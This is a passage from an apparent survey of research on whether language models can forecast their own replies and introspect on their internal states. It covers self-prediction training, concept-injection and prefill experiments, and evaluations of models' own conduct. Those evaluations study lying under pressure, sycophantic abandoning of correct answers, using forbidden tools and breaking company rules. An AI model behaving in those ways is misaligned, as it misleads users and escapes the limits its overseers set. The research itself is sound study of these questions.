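One of the nine tasks is to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. If edits change the answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95. A model that scores 0.93 does worse than this constant guess, with a skill of −0.02.

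The baseline is less helpful when the task is to predict the whole reply. Zeng and colleagues score those predictions by their similarity to the actual text and set the baseline at zero, so any overlap counts as skill. Two different models' replies to the same question may overlap a good deal, so a predictor could score above zero without knowledge of the particular model.

Strong models still make simple mistakes when predicting their own answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. With a short misleading statement added to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten. In a separate conversation, both models predicted that the added statement would not change their answer.

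In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a function that finds the largest item in a list. It used an explicit loop in two of five runs, but in all five after the researchers added an instruction to introduce variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_". Claude had predicted no change, reasoning that it could create the variables and still use Python's built-in "max" function. The correct answer depends on what most of the five runs did, so if a model uses a loop about half the time, that answer could change by chance.

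### Training a model to predict itself

Felix Binder and colleagues gave the method its best-known form in *Looking Inward*, a 2024 paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They reasoned that if a model has some inside knowledge of how it behaves, it should predict its own replies better than another model can, even if the other model has studied those replies. Their experiment had four steps:

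1. They recorded a first model's replies to many prompts and noted a property of each, such as one of its letters or whether it favoured a short-term or a long-term option.
2. They fine-tuned the first model on hypothetical questions about its own replies, with the correct answers.
3. They fine-tuned a second model on the same questions and answers, so that it learned to predict the first.
4. They tested both models on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in this training.

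The second model serves as a well-informed outside observer. It could learn anything about the first model's behavior that the first model itself could learn from the training examples.

In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, each model predicted its own replies better than another model predicted them. Llama 3 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, whereas GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama was still wrong about half the time, even though the replies were short and it had been trained for the task.

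The first model might have memorised facts about its behaviour during training and repeated them in the test. To check this, Binder and colleagues trained a model further so that it gave different replies, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, whereas a model relying on memorised facts would have kept describing the old behaviour. This shift suggests that the model was working out its answers from whatever currently produced its replies.

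Binder and colleagues' method worked on simple tasks, but they did not have the same success with more complex tasks or with ones that differed too much from the training examples. The result is therefore evidence that a model can predict its own short replies, but gives little reason to expect that it can predict the contents of an essay.

A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online post about the research, objected that a hypothetical question is just the original question in different words. The reply was that models do poorly on these questions before fine-tuning, which would be surprising if the two questions were equivalent. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 predicted itself less accurately than Llama 70B predicted it, and GPT-4 predicted itself only slightly better than other models did. This is a good answer for models that haven't been fine-tuned, but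 fine-tuning may have taught the models to answer the original question internally and then extract the property.

The advantage of self-prediction also does not appear in every experiment. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on their tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct forecasts. Average skill rose in all three models. But when they trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer, Qwen could outperform Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour. Pairing Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage for self-prediction. Better forecasts after training are therefore not enough to show that a model has inside knowledge of itself, because another capable model may improve just as much.

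### Predicting the next few words

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without fine-tuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. In one task, the model receives a creative writing prompt and has to predict the kth word of the reply it would give at temperature zero. It must name the word without writing out any reasoning first. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the word exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

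The ten named models scored between 38.2% (Hermes 4 405B) and 60.4% (Llama 3.3 70B). These scores are high for predicting exact words in open-ended writing, but they depend heavily on k. Predicting the first word takes almost the same computation as writing it, whereas the tenth word depends on the nine chosen before it.

Naphade and colleagues give the range of k as 1 to 10 in the main text but 1 to 3 in the appendix, which contains the exact prompts. If the appendix is right, the benchmark tests only the beginning of a reply. They also report only one overall score for each model, so readers can't see whether the score falls for later words. By the eighth token, the probes that Ma and Rui trained on ordinary text did no better than a guess based on word frequency, so a score near 60% would be remarkable for the tenth word but not for the first three.

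The results also lack a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Many replies to creative writing prompts start with the same few words, and the prompt uses "The" as its example of the required format. A forecaster that always answered "The" might do fairly well when k is 1.

The task has 200 prompts. A score of 60.4% is impossible with one prediction per prompt, so the researchers must have scored more than one prediction for some prompts, perhaps for different values of k. With 200 to 500 predictions per model, the standard error is about two to four percentage points. Six of the ten models scored between 55.8% and 60.4%, too close for the test to rank them reliably.

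### Predicting a verdict before reasoning

Another task in Introspect-Bench asks a model to predict the conclusion it will reach after a long chain of thought. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, A and B. They kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most, so that the verdict would not be obvious. For each dilemma, they obtained three sets of probabilities from the model being tested:

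- p, the average of the probabilities it gave for A and B after reasoning step by step, over ten runs;
- p*, the probabilities it gave when asked to decide at once;
- p′, the probabilities it gave when asked to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning.

They then measured how far p* and p′ were from p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)),

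where the sum runs over the two actions. It is zero if p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning, 0.5 when deciding at once and 0.7 when predicting its own verdict. With natural logarithms, the immediate decision has a divergence of about 0.19 and the prediction about 0.03, so the prediction is much closer.

The immediate decision is a useful baseline because, if reasoning rarely changed that decision, a model could predict its verdict just by repeating it. GPT-5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its eventual verdicts than its immediate decisions were. Naphade and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they reason.

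That conclusion is too strong, because the two prompts may differ in ways unrelated to self-knowledge. Mentioning a careful, step-by-step process may lead the model to give a more balanced answer, which would tend to resemble the answer it gives after reasoning. One could test this by asking the model what a thoughtful person would conclude, without mentioning the model itself. If those answers were just as close to p, the model would not need self-knowledge to make the forecast.

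Ashok and May's probes, described in the previous section, also predicted answers that came after reasoning. Together with the GPT-5.2 result, their work makes it plausible that a model often leans towards its eventual answer before it starts to write.

### The comparison with other models

Naphade and colleagues also asked each model to predict the others. Across the four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). But the comparison covers only about ten models, and the paper describes it in two different ways. The main text compares each model's score with the average of all the others, while a figure caption refers to the best-scoring ones.

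This comparison is also less demanding than Binder and colleagues' version, because the other models had not been trained on the target's replies. An untrained model asked for the second word of GPT-4o's reply may simply give the second word it would write itself, which will often be wrong because the two models write differently. Comparing GPT-4o with a model trained on a few thousand of its replies would better test whether GPT-4o has information about itself that other models can't learn.

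In a smaller experiment, Naphade and colleagues studied how this ability could arise without training in self-prediction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of each reply was an arbitrary word from a list of 50. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be, which it had not been asked in training, and it often answered correctly. Because the model could output only words from the list during this test, it may have learned to link each question with a word and produced that word whenever the question appeared, whether or not it understood the request for a prediction.

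### What the attention analysis found

Naphade and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B to find out why predicted verdicts differ from immediate ones. They compared a run in which the model decided at once with one in which it predicted its later verdict. They converted the hidden states at each layer into a preference for A or B, and in a sample dilemma the two runs diverged at layer 60. They then compared how the last token of each prompt distributed its attention. The last token gave 0.059 of its attention to itself when the model decided at once, but only 0.008 when the model predicted its later verdict, and the rest of its attention was then more evenly spread.

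They call this spreading "attention diffusion" and found it consistently across the dilemmas. To test whether it affected the answer, they replaced the attention pattern in the immediate decision with the one from the prediction. This produced 23.9% of the shift in preference between the two runs, so most of the difference must come from something else.

The prediction prompt is also longer than the prompt for an immediate decision. The extra tokens give the network more positions to attend to, which could explain some of the spread in attention. Naphade and colleagues suggest that this spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, much as written reasoning would. If so, the model may predict its verdict more accurately because it analyzes the dilemma more thoroughly, without representing its own future reasoning.

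### The self-simulation hypothesis

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a reply by simulating itself. In the animal list example, the earlier layers would compute "otter", as they would if the model were really adding to the list. Later layers would extract the second letter, and the model would output "t". All of this could happen in one forward pass.

This would explain the main results of their experiment. Further training that changes the model's replies would also change the simulated replies, so the predictions would change too. A second model cannot run the first model's network, so it has to rely on what it learned from examples. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that the result is consistent with self-simulation, though they set a stricter standard for introspection.

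*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests whether a model uses the same internal computation to produce its behaviour and to report on it. A question about the model's behaviour contains the original prompt, so the researchers could make the same changes to the hidden states for that text when the model answered the prompt and when it reported on its answer. They measured how much each change shifted the answer and the report. If the two rely on the same computation, changes that strongly affect one should strongly affect the other.

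The correlation between the two effects was only 0.53 in a comparison model whose reports matched its current behaviour no better than its original behaviour. Even this moderate correlation is a reason for caution, because both questions contain the same text. Altering the states for that text probably affects both answers somewhat, even if the model does not simulate itself.

Self-simulation in one forward pass should fail when the predicted property depends on many steps of generation. To find the 200th word of a story, the network would have to work out the preceding 199, which takes more sequential steps than its fixed number of layers allows. The models Binder and colleagues tested failed on complex tasks, as the self-simulation hypothesis predicts, though insufficient training could also explain these failures.

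A model can settle some properties of a long reply early. If a user asks a question in French, the model can predict that its 500-word answer will be in French without simulating any of it. Under the hypothesis, prediction should be hard when many dependent steps separate the prompt from the property, not whenever the reply is long. A good test would keep the length of the reply constant and vary the number of steps. For example, a researcher could have a model reply with the result of two, ten or fifty successive operations on a number, and ask it beforehand whether the result will be odd. The operations would need to have no shortcut for working out whether the result is odd or even.

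The failures that Zeng and colleagues found show another limit. The forecasting prompt presents the original and edited problems together and marks the changes. This may make a misleading statement easier to recognise than when the model sees only the edited problem. Even a perfect simulation of the model's response to the forecasting prompt could then mispredict its response to the edited problem alone.

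A model with the right tools can avoid this by sending the prompt to a fresh copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation, and proposes letting them query a copy directly. The copy sees only the hypothetical situation, so its reply shows what the model would have done. Like any forecast made by running the model, this takes as much computation as generating a reply.

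### Stating the length in advance

Length is a useful test case because it usually depends on the whole reply. In *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023) gave several models 175 prompts and asked them to write an estimate of their reply's length in words before writing the reply. They then compared estimates of this kind with replies that the models wrote to the original prompts without seeing an estimate. The table shows the average error in words.

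| Model | Reply follows the estimate | Reply written separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 100 |
| Claude | 37 | 63 |
| ChatGPT | 51 | 89 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 123 | 122 |

GPT-4's estimates were more than four times as accurate when it could see them while writing its replies. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Claude adjusted their replies to fit the estimates, whereas the small Vicuna models almost ignored them. This is the difference between forecasting and commitment discussed earlier. Someone who looked only at the first column would greatly overestimate how well GPT-4 could predict the reply it would otherwise have given.

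The second column has no baseline, so it does not show whether GPT-4's estimates were better than always guessing its median length. It also cannot be used to rank the models, because models that write longer or more variable replies are harder to predict.

Zheng and colleagues reduced Vicuna-7B's average error from 193 to 63 by fine-tuning it to predict the length of the longest of its four replies to each of 10,000 prompts. They present this as better than other models could do, but only Vicuna received that form of training. With another method, which adds a special token for length, Vicuna's error was 84, compared with 81 for LLaMA-7B and 92 for the much smaller GPT-2. With a small network reading the models' hidden states, Vicuna's error was 73 and the other two models' errors were both 127. Vicuna's advantage at predicting itself therefore depended on the method.

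More recent models still have difficulty predicting their output on long tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 software problems. These tasks involve many rounds of reading files, running tools and editing code. Before estimating, a model could inspect the files and run preliminary commands, so it could do part of the work it was forecasting.

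The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models underestimated how many tokens they would need. Chance explains some of the error, since token use typically varied about twofold across four runs on the same problem. But chance alone would not make every model's estimates too low.

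Forecasting could also be expensive. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task, yet neither model had the best correlation. With GPT-5.2, the forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task, and the correlation was moderate. Bai and colleagues think such estimates could still be good enough to warn users about unusually expensive tasks.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how many seconds they would take to complete each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too high and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Their estimates still tended to rise with the actual time, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35 respectively. The estimates of two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, did not correlate significantly with the actual time.

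Garikaparthi also gave the models pairs of tasks and asked which would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task labelled as more difficult took less time, and GPT-5 chose correctly in two of them. This suggests that GPT-5 was judging time by apparent difficulty, but Garikaparthi had picked those pairs because that rule would fail on them, and in some pairs the times differed by less than a second.

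Time is also harder to predict than length, because it depends on the machine running the model as well as on the reply. Garikaparthi estimates that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer. Even a model that could predict every word of its reply would need information about the machine to predict the time.

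## Whether correct self-predictions come from introspection

A model can correctly predict its own behavior in several ways. Suppose it predicts that it will refuse a certain request. The prediction may draw on hidden states that already make refusal likely. It may reflect a pattern in the training data, where chat assistants usually refuse such requests. Or the question may cause the model to process the request as it would if it were actually answering it, and so produce the same result.

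Each of these routes can fail where another succeeds. A forecast from general knowledge goes wrong when the model behaves differently from other assistants, which is when people most need a forecast. Working out the answer from scratch has the limits of self-simulation described in the previous section. Reading a hidden state can reveal only what the state already contains.

### Rival definitions

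One common test of introspection is privileged access, meaning that a model predicts itself better than outsiders with comparable information do. Binder and colleagues applied this test by comparing a model with a second model trained on the first model's replies.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a weaker, "lightweight" definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Their example is a model that writes a sentence and then correctly judges from it whether its own sampling temperature is high or low.

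Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025; ICML 2026), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now report a fever accurately, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. The process may still make mistakes.

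If we extend this test to forecasts, it is hard to pass for short replies. Suppose a model uses one forward pass to predict the first word of its reply. An outsider who can run the model could use one forward pass on the original prompt to get the word itself, without error under greedy decoding, so the forecast can't be more accurate. A one-pass forecast of the conclusion of a 5,000-token chain of thought could pass, because running the model would take thousands of passes. The forecast would also have to be more accurate than outside methods that use little compute, such as Ashok and May's probes. Whether those are a fair comparison depends on whether we count the compute used to train them.

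In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions for a model's report of its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output does not qualify. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a network so that it tends to output "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" because of how the question is worded, then add "love" because of the stimulation. The answer is accurate, but the model may not have represented its own state before giving it.

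Lindsey also separates introspection from self-modelling, which is knowing how one would respond to a given prompt. On this view, most of the self-predictions in the previous section count as self-modelling, even when they are correct and no outsider could predict the output as well.

Singh and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that introspection requires both privileged access and "second-order computation", in which the network represents something about its own representations. They point out that accuracy cannot establish second-order computation. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold could reliably detect tampering without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

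The definitions disagree about a model that silently works out its reply and then reports a property of it:

| Whose test | Does this count as introspection? |
|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | yes, if the model beats a second model trained on its replies |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | only if no outside method of equal or lower cost is as reliable |
| Lindsey | no, this is self-modelling |
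| Singh and colleagues | no, this is privileged access without second-order computation |

This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to know whether the forecasts will stay accurate in new situations, or whether to trust a model's reports about its reasoning. Someone who only wants an accurate forecast can ignore it.

### Access to one's own word probabilities

Next-token probabilities are convenient for testing a model's self-knowledge because researchers can measure them exactly and compare them with the model's reports. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made this comparison for 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

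Their first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly, as

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

and then asked the model which sentence was better English, measuring how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should agree with its own direct preferences better than with another model's.

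A model's predictions may match its own behavior better than other models' behavior without introspection, because similar models agree with each other and every model is most similar to itself. So the researchers included nearly identical models, such as copies of one OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. A model with privileged access to itself should match its own behavior better than that of a nearly identical model.

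On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, the correlation between answers and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. It was no higher then than when they came from two nearly identical models. After the researchers controlled for similarity between models, the models' answers matched their own preferences slightly less well than expected. Most models still judged the sentences accurately, so they had understood the question.

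The second experiment is more relevant to predicting upcoming output. The models saw the beginning of a text and two candidate next words, and had to choose the better continuation. The 4,000 items came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Again, a model's own probabilities predicted its choices no better than other models' probabilities did, even on the nonsense and random strings, where there was no correct answer for the models to agree on.

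This is good evidence that a model not trained to predict itself does not answer such questions by looking up what it would write. However, the question was which word is *better*, and a model could answer that without trying to predict itself. The result also does not contradict Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models to predict themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the results may differ because of this fine-tuning and because Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were.

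### Judging one's own temperature

Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated Comsa and Shanahan's temperature test with two GPT and two Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game) and then judged whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for neither. The actual temperature ranged from 0 to 2.

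All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, the models judged whether sentences had been written at a low or high temperature, with the two settings clearly apart. They did no better than chance, and models that had just written a sentence did no better than other models that read it along with the prompt.

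A negative result was likely here because the software applies the temperature to the scores after the network's forward pass. Before the first token is selected, the hidden states therefore contain no information about the temperature. The model can get evidence of it only from the tokens the software then selects.

That evidence could in principle give the model an advantage over an outsider, because the model has computed how probable each token was. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that networks represent how surprising the latest token was, given their earlier predictions. A long run of surprising tokens would suggest a high temperature. A single short sentence contains little such evidence, and the models in the temperature test seem to have judged by style.

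A model that does not know its temperature also cannot give exact probabilities for its own replies, even if it could read its scores perfectly. As in the toy model, the same scores give different probabilities at different temperatures.

### Labels made from hidden states

Some researchers have tried to test introspection with tasks whose correct answers are calculated from the model's hidden states. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences labeled according to its own hidden states, and the model learned to label new sentences correctly.

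Singh and colleagues show that this does not require access to the hidden states. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them, and these did at least as well as the models. They also made labels from a probe trained on randomly shuffled answers, which removed the link with the sentences' meaning. These labels still came from the hidden states, but the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

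They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report how strongly they hold a belief. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had to classify how far their hidden states favoured a learned fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false statement in the prompt. On the learned fact, Gemma scored 48%, while a classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57%.

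The same objection applies to forecasts of output, such as predictions of refusal that the prompt's wording alone could support.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the hidden states while leaving the text alone. The steps were:

1. Record the model's hidden states just before it answers "Tell me about bread".
2. Subtract the average hidden states for many other words, which leaves a pattern that stands for bread.
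3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its network, and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Add the pattern at one layer while asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A trial succeeded only if the model reported a thought before naming the concept and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the injection layer and strength that worked best. None of the publicly released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3%. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

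The ability depends heavily on the prompt and the model's training. When the model was asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injections, only 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. Models trained only to predict text, and not later trained as assistants, showed no net ability because they too often reported an injection when there was none.

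Even a perfect score would show only that the model can detect its current state, because the experiment did not test whether it could predict its reply. The two abilities are related, since a strong enough injection makes the model talk about the injected concept. A model that detects "bread" therefore has some information about what it may write.

### Detecting that something is there without knowing what

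*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often detected that a concept had been injected but rarely named it correctly. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. If the models had some sense of the concept's content, their wrong answers should have resembled the right one.

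Further tests measured detection of an injection separately from naming the injected concept. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was in a later layer. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took longer, up to about 43 words for one layer. Qwen therefore seems to detect an anomaly early and then guess the concept, getting it right mainly when continued injection pushes the concept into its output.

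Some of the detections may also be false. At many layers, the injection made Qwen as likely to report that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. At the better layers, these rates were lower than those for the main question, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is still real.

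*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma-3-27B detects an injected concept. Some features make the model answer "no" by default. Other features, in layers soon after the injection, respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the first group, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate machinery in later layers.

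The ability to detect an injected thought appeared with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, but not when a model only imitated good replies. Before either kind of training, Gemma reported an injected thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Training also seems to suppress this ability. Assistants learn to deny having thoughts, and detection rose sharply when the researchers removed the direction in the hidden states that drives refusals.

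| Model | Detects the injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% or more | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, refusal direction removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent replies. Their false-alarm rates are based on few trials, and finding no false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

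Naming what is unusual matters more for forecasting than detecting that something is unusual, because detection may indicate that the next reply will be odd but not what it will be about. The effect of removing the refusal direction is more encouraging, since it shows that a model can fail to report information that its network contains and could use. A poor stated forecast therefore does not prove that the model has no relevant information.

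### Tampering through the prompt

Singh and colleagues question whether models are reporting on their internal states even when they detect an injection. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual only in trials with an injection, so a general sense that something was odd would have been enough to detect one. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its hidden states.

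Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both passed the original test, with few false alarms on normal trials. But they often classified the obsessive prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect irregularity in general, and that the test gives no evidence that the models monitor their hidden states. They do not claim to have shown that models cannot introspect. A model's report can also be wrong about the cause of a state but right about the state itself. Similarly, a person may notice a tune running through their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio. The cause matters less for predicting output, since either kind of manipulation can make the model write about the concept.

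### Information that is present and information that is reported

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured both the information in a model's hidden state and the model's own report on the same trials. The model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers disturbed its hidden states at one of them, and it then had to say which one. The researchers also tried to identify the sentence by applying a linear probe to the hidden state at the point where the model would answer. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

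| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, then, the probe could read the answer from the hidden state almost perfectly, but the model could not report it. The gap had mostly closed by release, though this depended on which layer was disturbed. Disturbing layer 6 instead of the first layer lowered the released model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none.

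The untrained network had random parameters, so it had learned nothing about language or itself, yet a probe could find a trace of the disturbance. In a separate test of random networks with a stronger disturbance, the trace was still detectable 256 tokens after the list. A successful probe therefore does not show that a network has learned to represent the quantity, let alone that the network monitors it.

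Wen and colleagues found a similar gap for reply length. Rubin and colleagues found evidence that training can sometimes teach a model to report what a probe can already find, but they deliberately planted a strong signal in the hidden states. Information about an unwritten reply may be much weaker, or absent.

### Words put in the model's mouth

One of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on self-prediction, because it concerns what the model was about to write. The researcher shows the model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind, but prefills the reply (writes part of it for the model) with a word such as "bread". The researcher then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually answers that it was an accident.

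The model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" does not fit. To test this, Lindsey repeated the experiment with the pattern for "bread" added to the hidden states at the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then claimed much more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Adding a pattern for another word, or adding the "bread" pattern after the reply, did not have this effect. The text was the same each time, so the model must have used hidden states from before the word appeared.

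Those states normally contain the network's prediction of its own next word. The experiment therefore suggests that the model can still access this prediction later and compare it with what appears in the text. That is some knowledge of an intended output, but the model shows it only after a word has appeared. The test covers a single word and does not establish that the model could have announced it beforehand. The injections also worked best at a different layer from those in the planted-concept experiment, which suggests a different mechanism.

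In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recognise longer insertions. They asked about minor preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster video games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice and asked the model whether it had written everything attributed to it. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never identified its own text as inserted. With the most helpful prompt, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

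These rates do not measure the model's access to its earlier intentions, since it may instead be noticing an unfamiliar style. In a test with records of programming work, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags left by the testing software, and removing them changed the results considerably. False alarms also depend on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the programming records it saw, including most of its own successful ones.

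### A topic chosen before the first word

G. and Lindsey found signs that models can commit to more than the next word. Given open-ended prompts that allowed many topics, models trained as assistants had largely settled on a topic before the first token of the reply, whereas models trained only to predict text had not. When the researchers prefilled the start of a reply on a different topic, the assistants became less certain about each following token, so the early choice affected how they continued.

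The same models were more certain when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The models could also report that someone had prefilled a reply, but this ability relied on a different mechanism, which operated only just before they answered the question.

An assistant may therefore already have a topic, and react when the text departs from it, without being able to state the topic in advance. Asking for the topic in a separate conversation would test this.

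### Teaching a model to report its own state

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about their own processing. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are. The questions included which token the model had ranked third at a given word in the conversation, what probability it had given to the token that came next, and which of its specialised sub-networks had processed a word. Researchers can check every answer against the network's computation.

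The models learned to answer many of these questions. The right answers changed as training changed the networks, so Geiping recalculated them at every step. When an answer had changed, the trained models mostly gave the current one, which suggests they were reading their current state rather than repeating memorised answers. They could not detect very small differences. When two sub-networks were almost tied and rounding decided which one processed a word, the models usually named one of the two but could only guess which was right.

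The trained models' reports tracked their own next-token probabilities, which Song, Mahowald and Hu did not find in models without this training. This shows that training can connect a model's stated answers to its internal states. But the questions covered only words already in the conversation and, at most, the next token. To predict the fiftieth token of a reply, the model would need an internal state that already contained that token, and Ma and Rui's results give little reason to expect one.

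## Forecasting one's own conduct and success

People who rely on language models often want forecasts that cover more than one reply, such as how often a model will drop a correct answer when a user objects, whether it will break a company's rules for an insistent customer, or whether it can repair a faulty program. These outcomes depend on many possible replies or on a long series of actions, so a model cannot predict them by working out one reply in advance.

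### Predicted and measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' forecasts of their own conduct with measurements from nine evaluations. The evaluations covered behaviors including demographic bias, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools and breaking an airline's booking rules. The study tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

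One evaluation tested whether models can predict how often they will abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees. A model answered exam questions in many subjects, and whenever it was right, a simulated user insisted on a different option. The researchers recorded how often the model switched in each subject. They also described the situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would switch. The score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A model that made the same prediction for every subject scored 0, as Llama-3.3-70B did by predicting that it would never switch.

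The table shows average correlations over all the evaluations and models.

| Information supplied | Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | the model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | the model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | the model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
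| The exact test items | the model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | the model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | their average, with no questions asked | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions. When given the exact items, a model predicted its own behaviour about as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about itself.

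### Why a correct forecast may not be about the model

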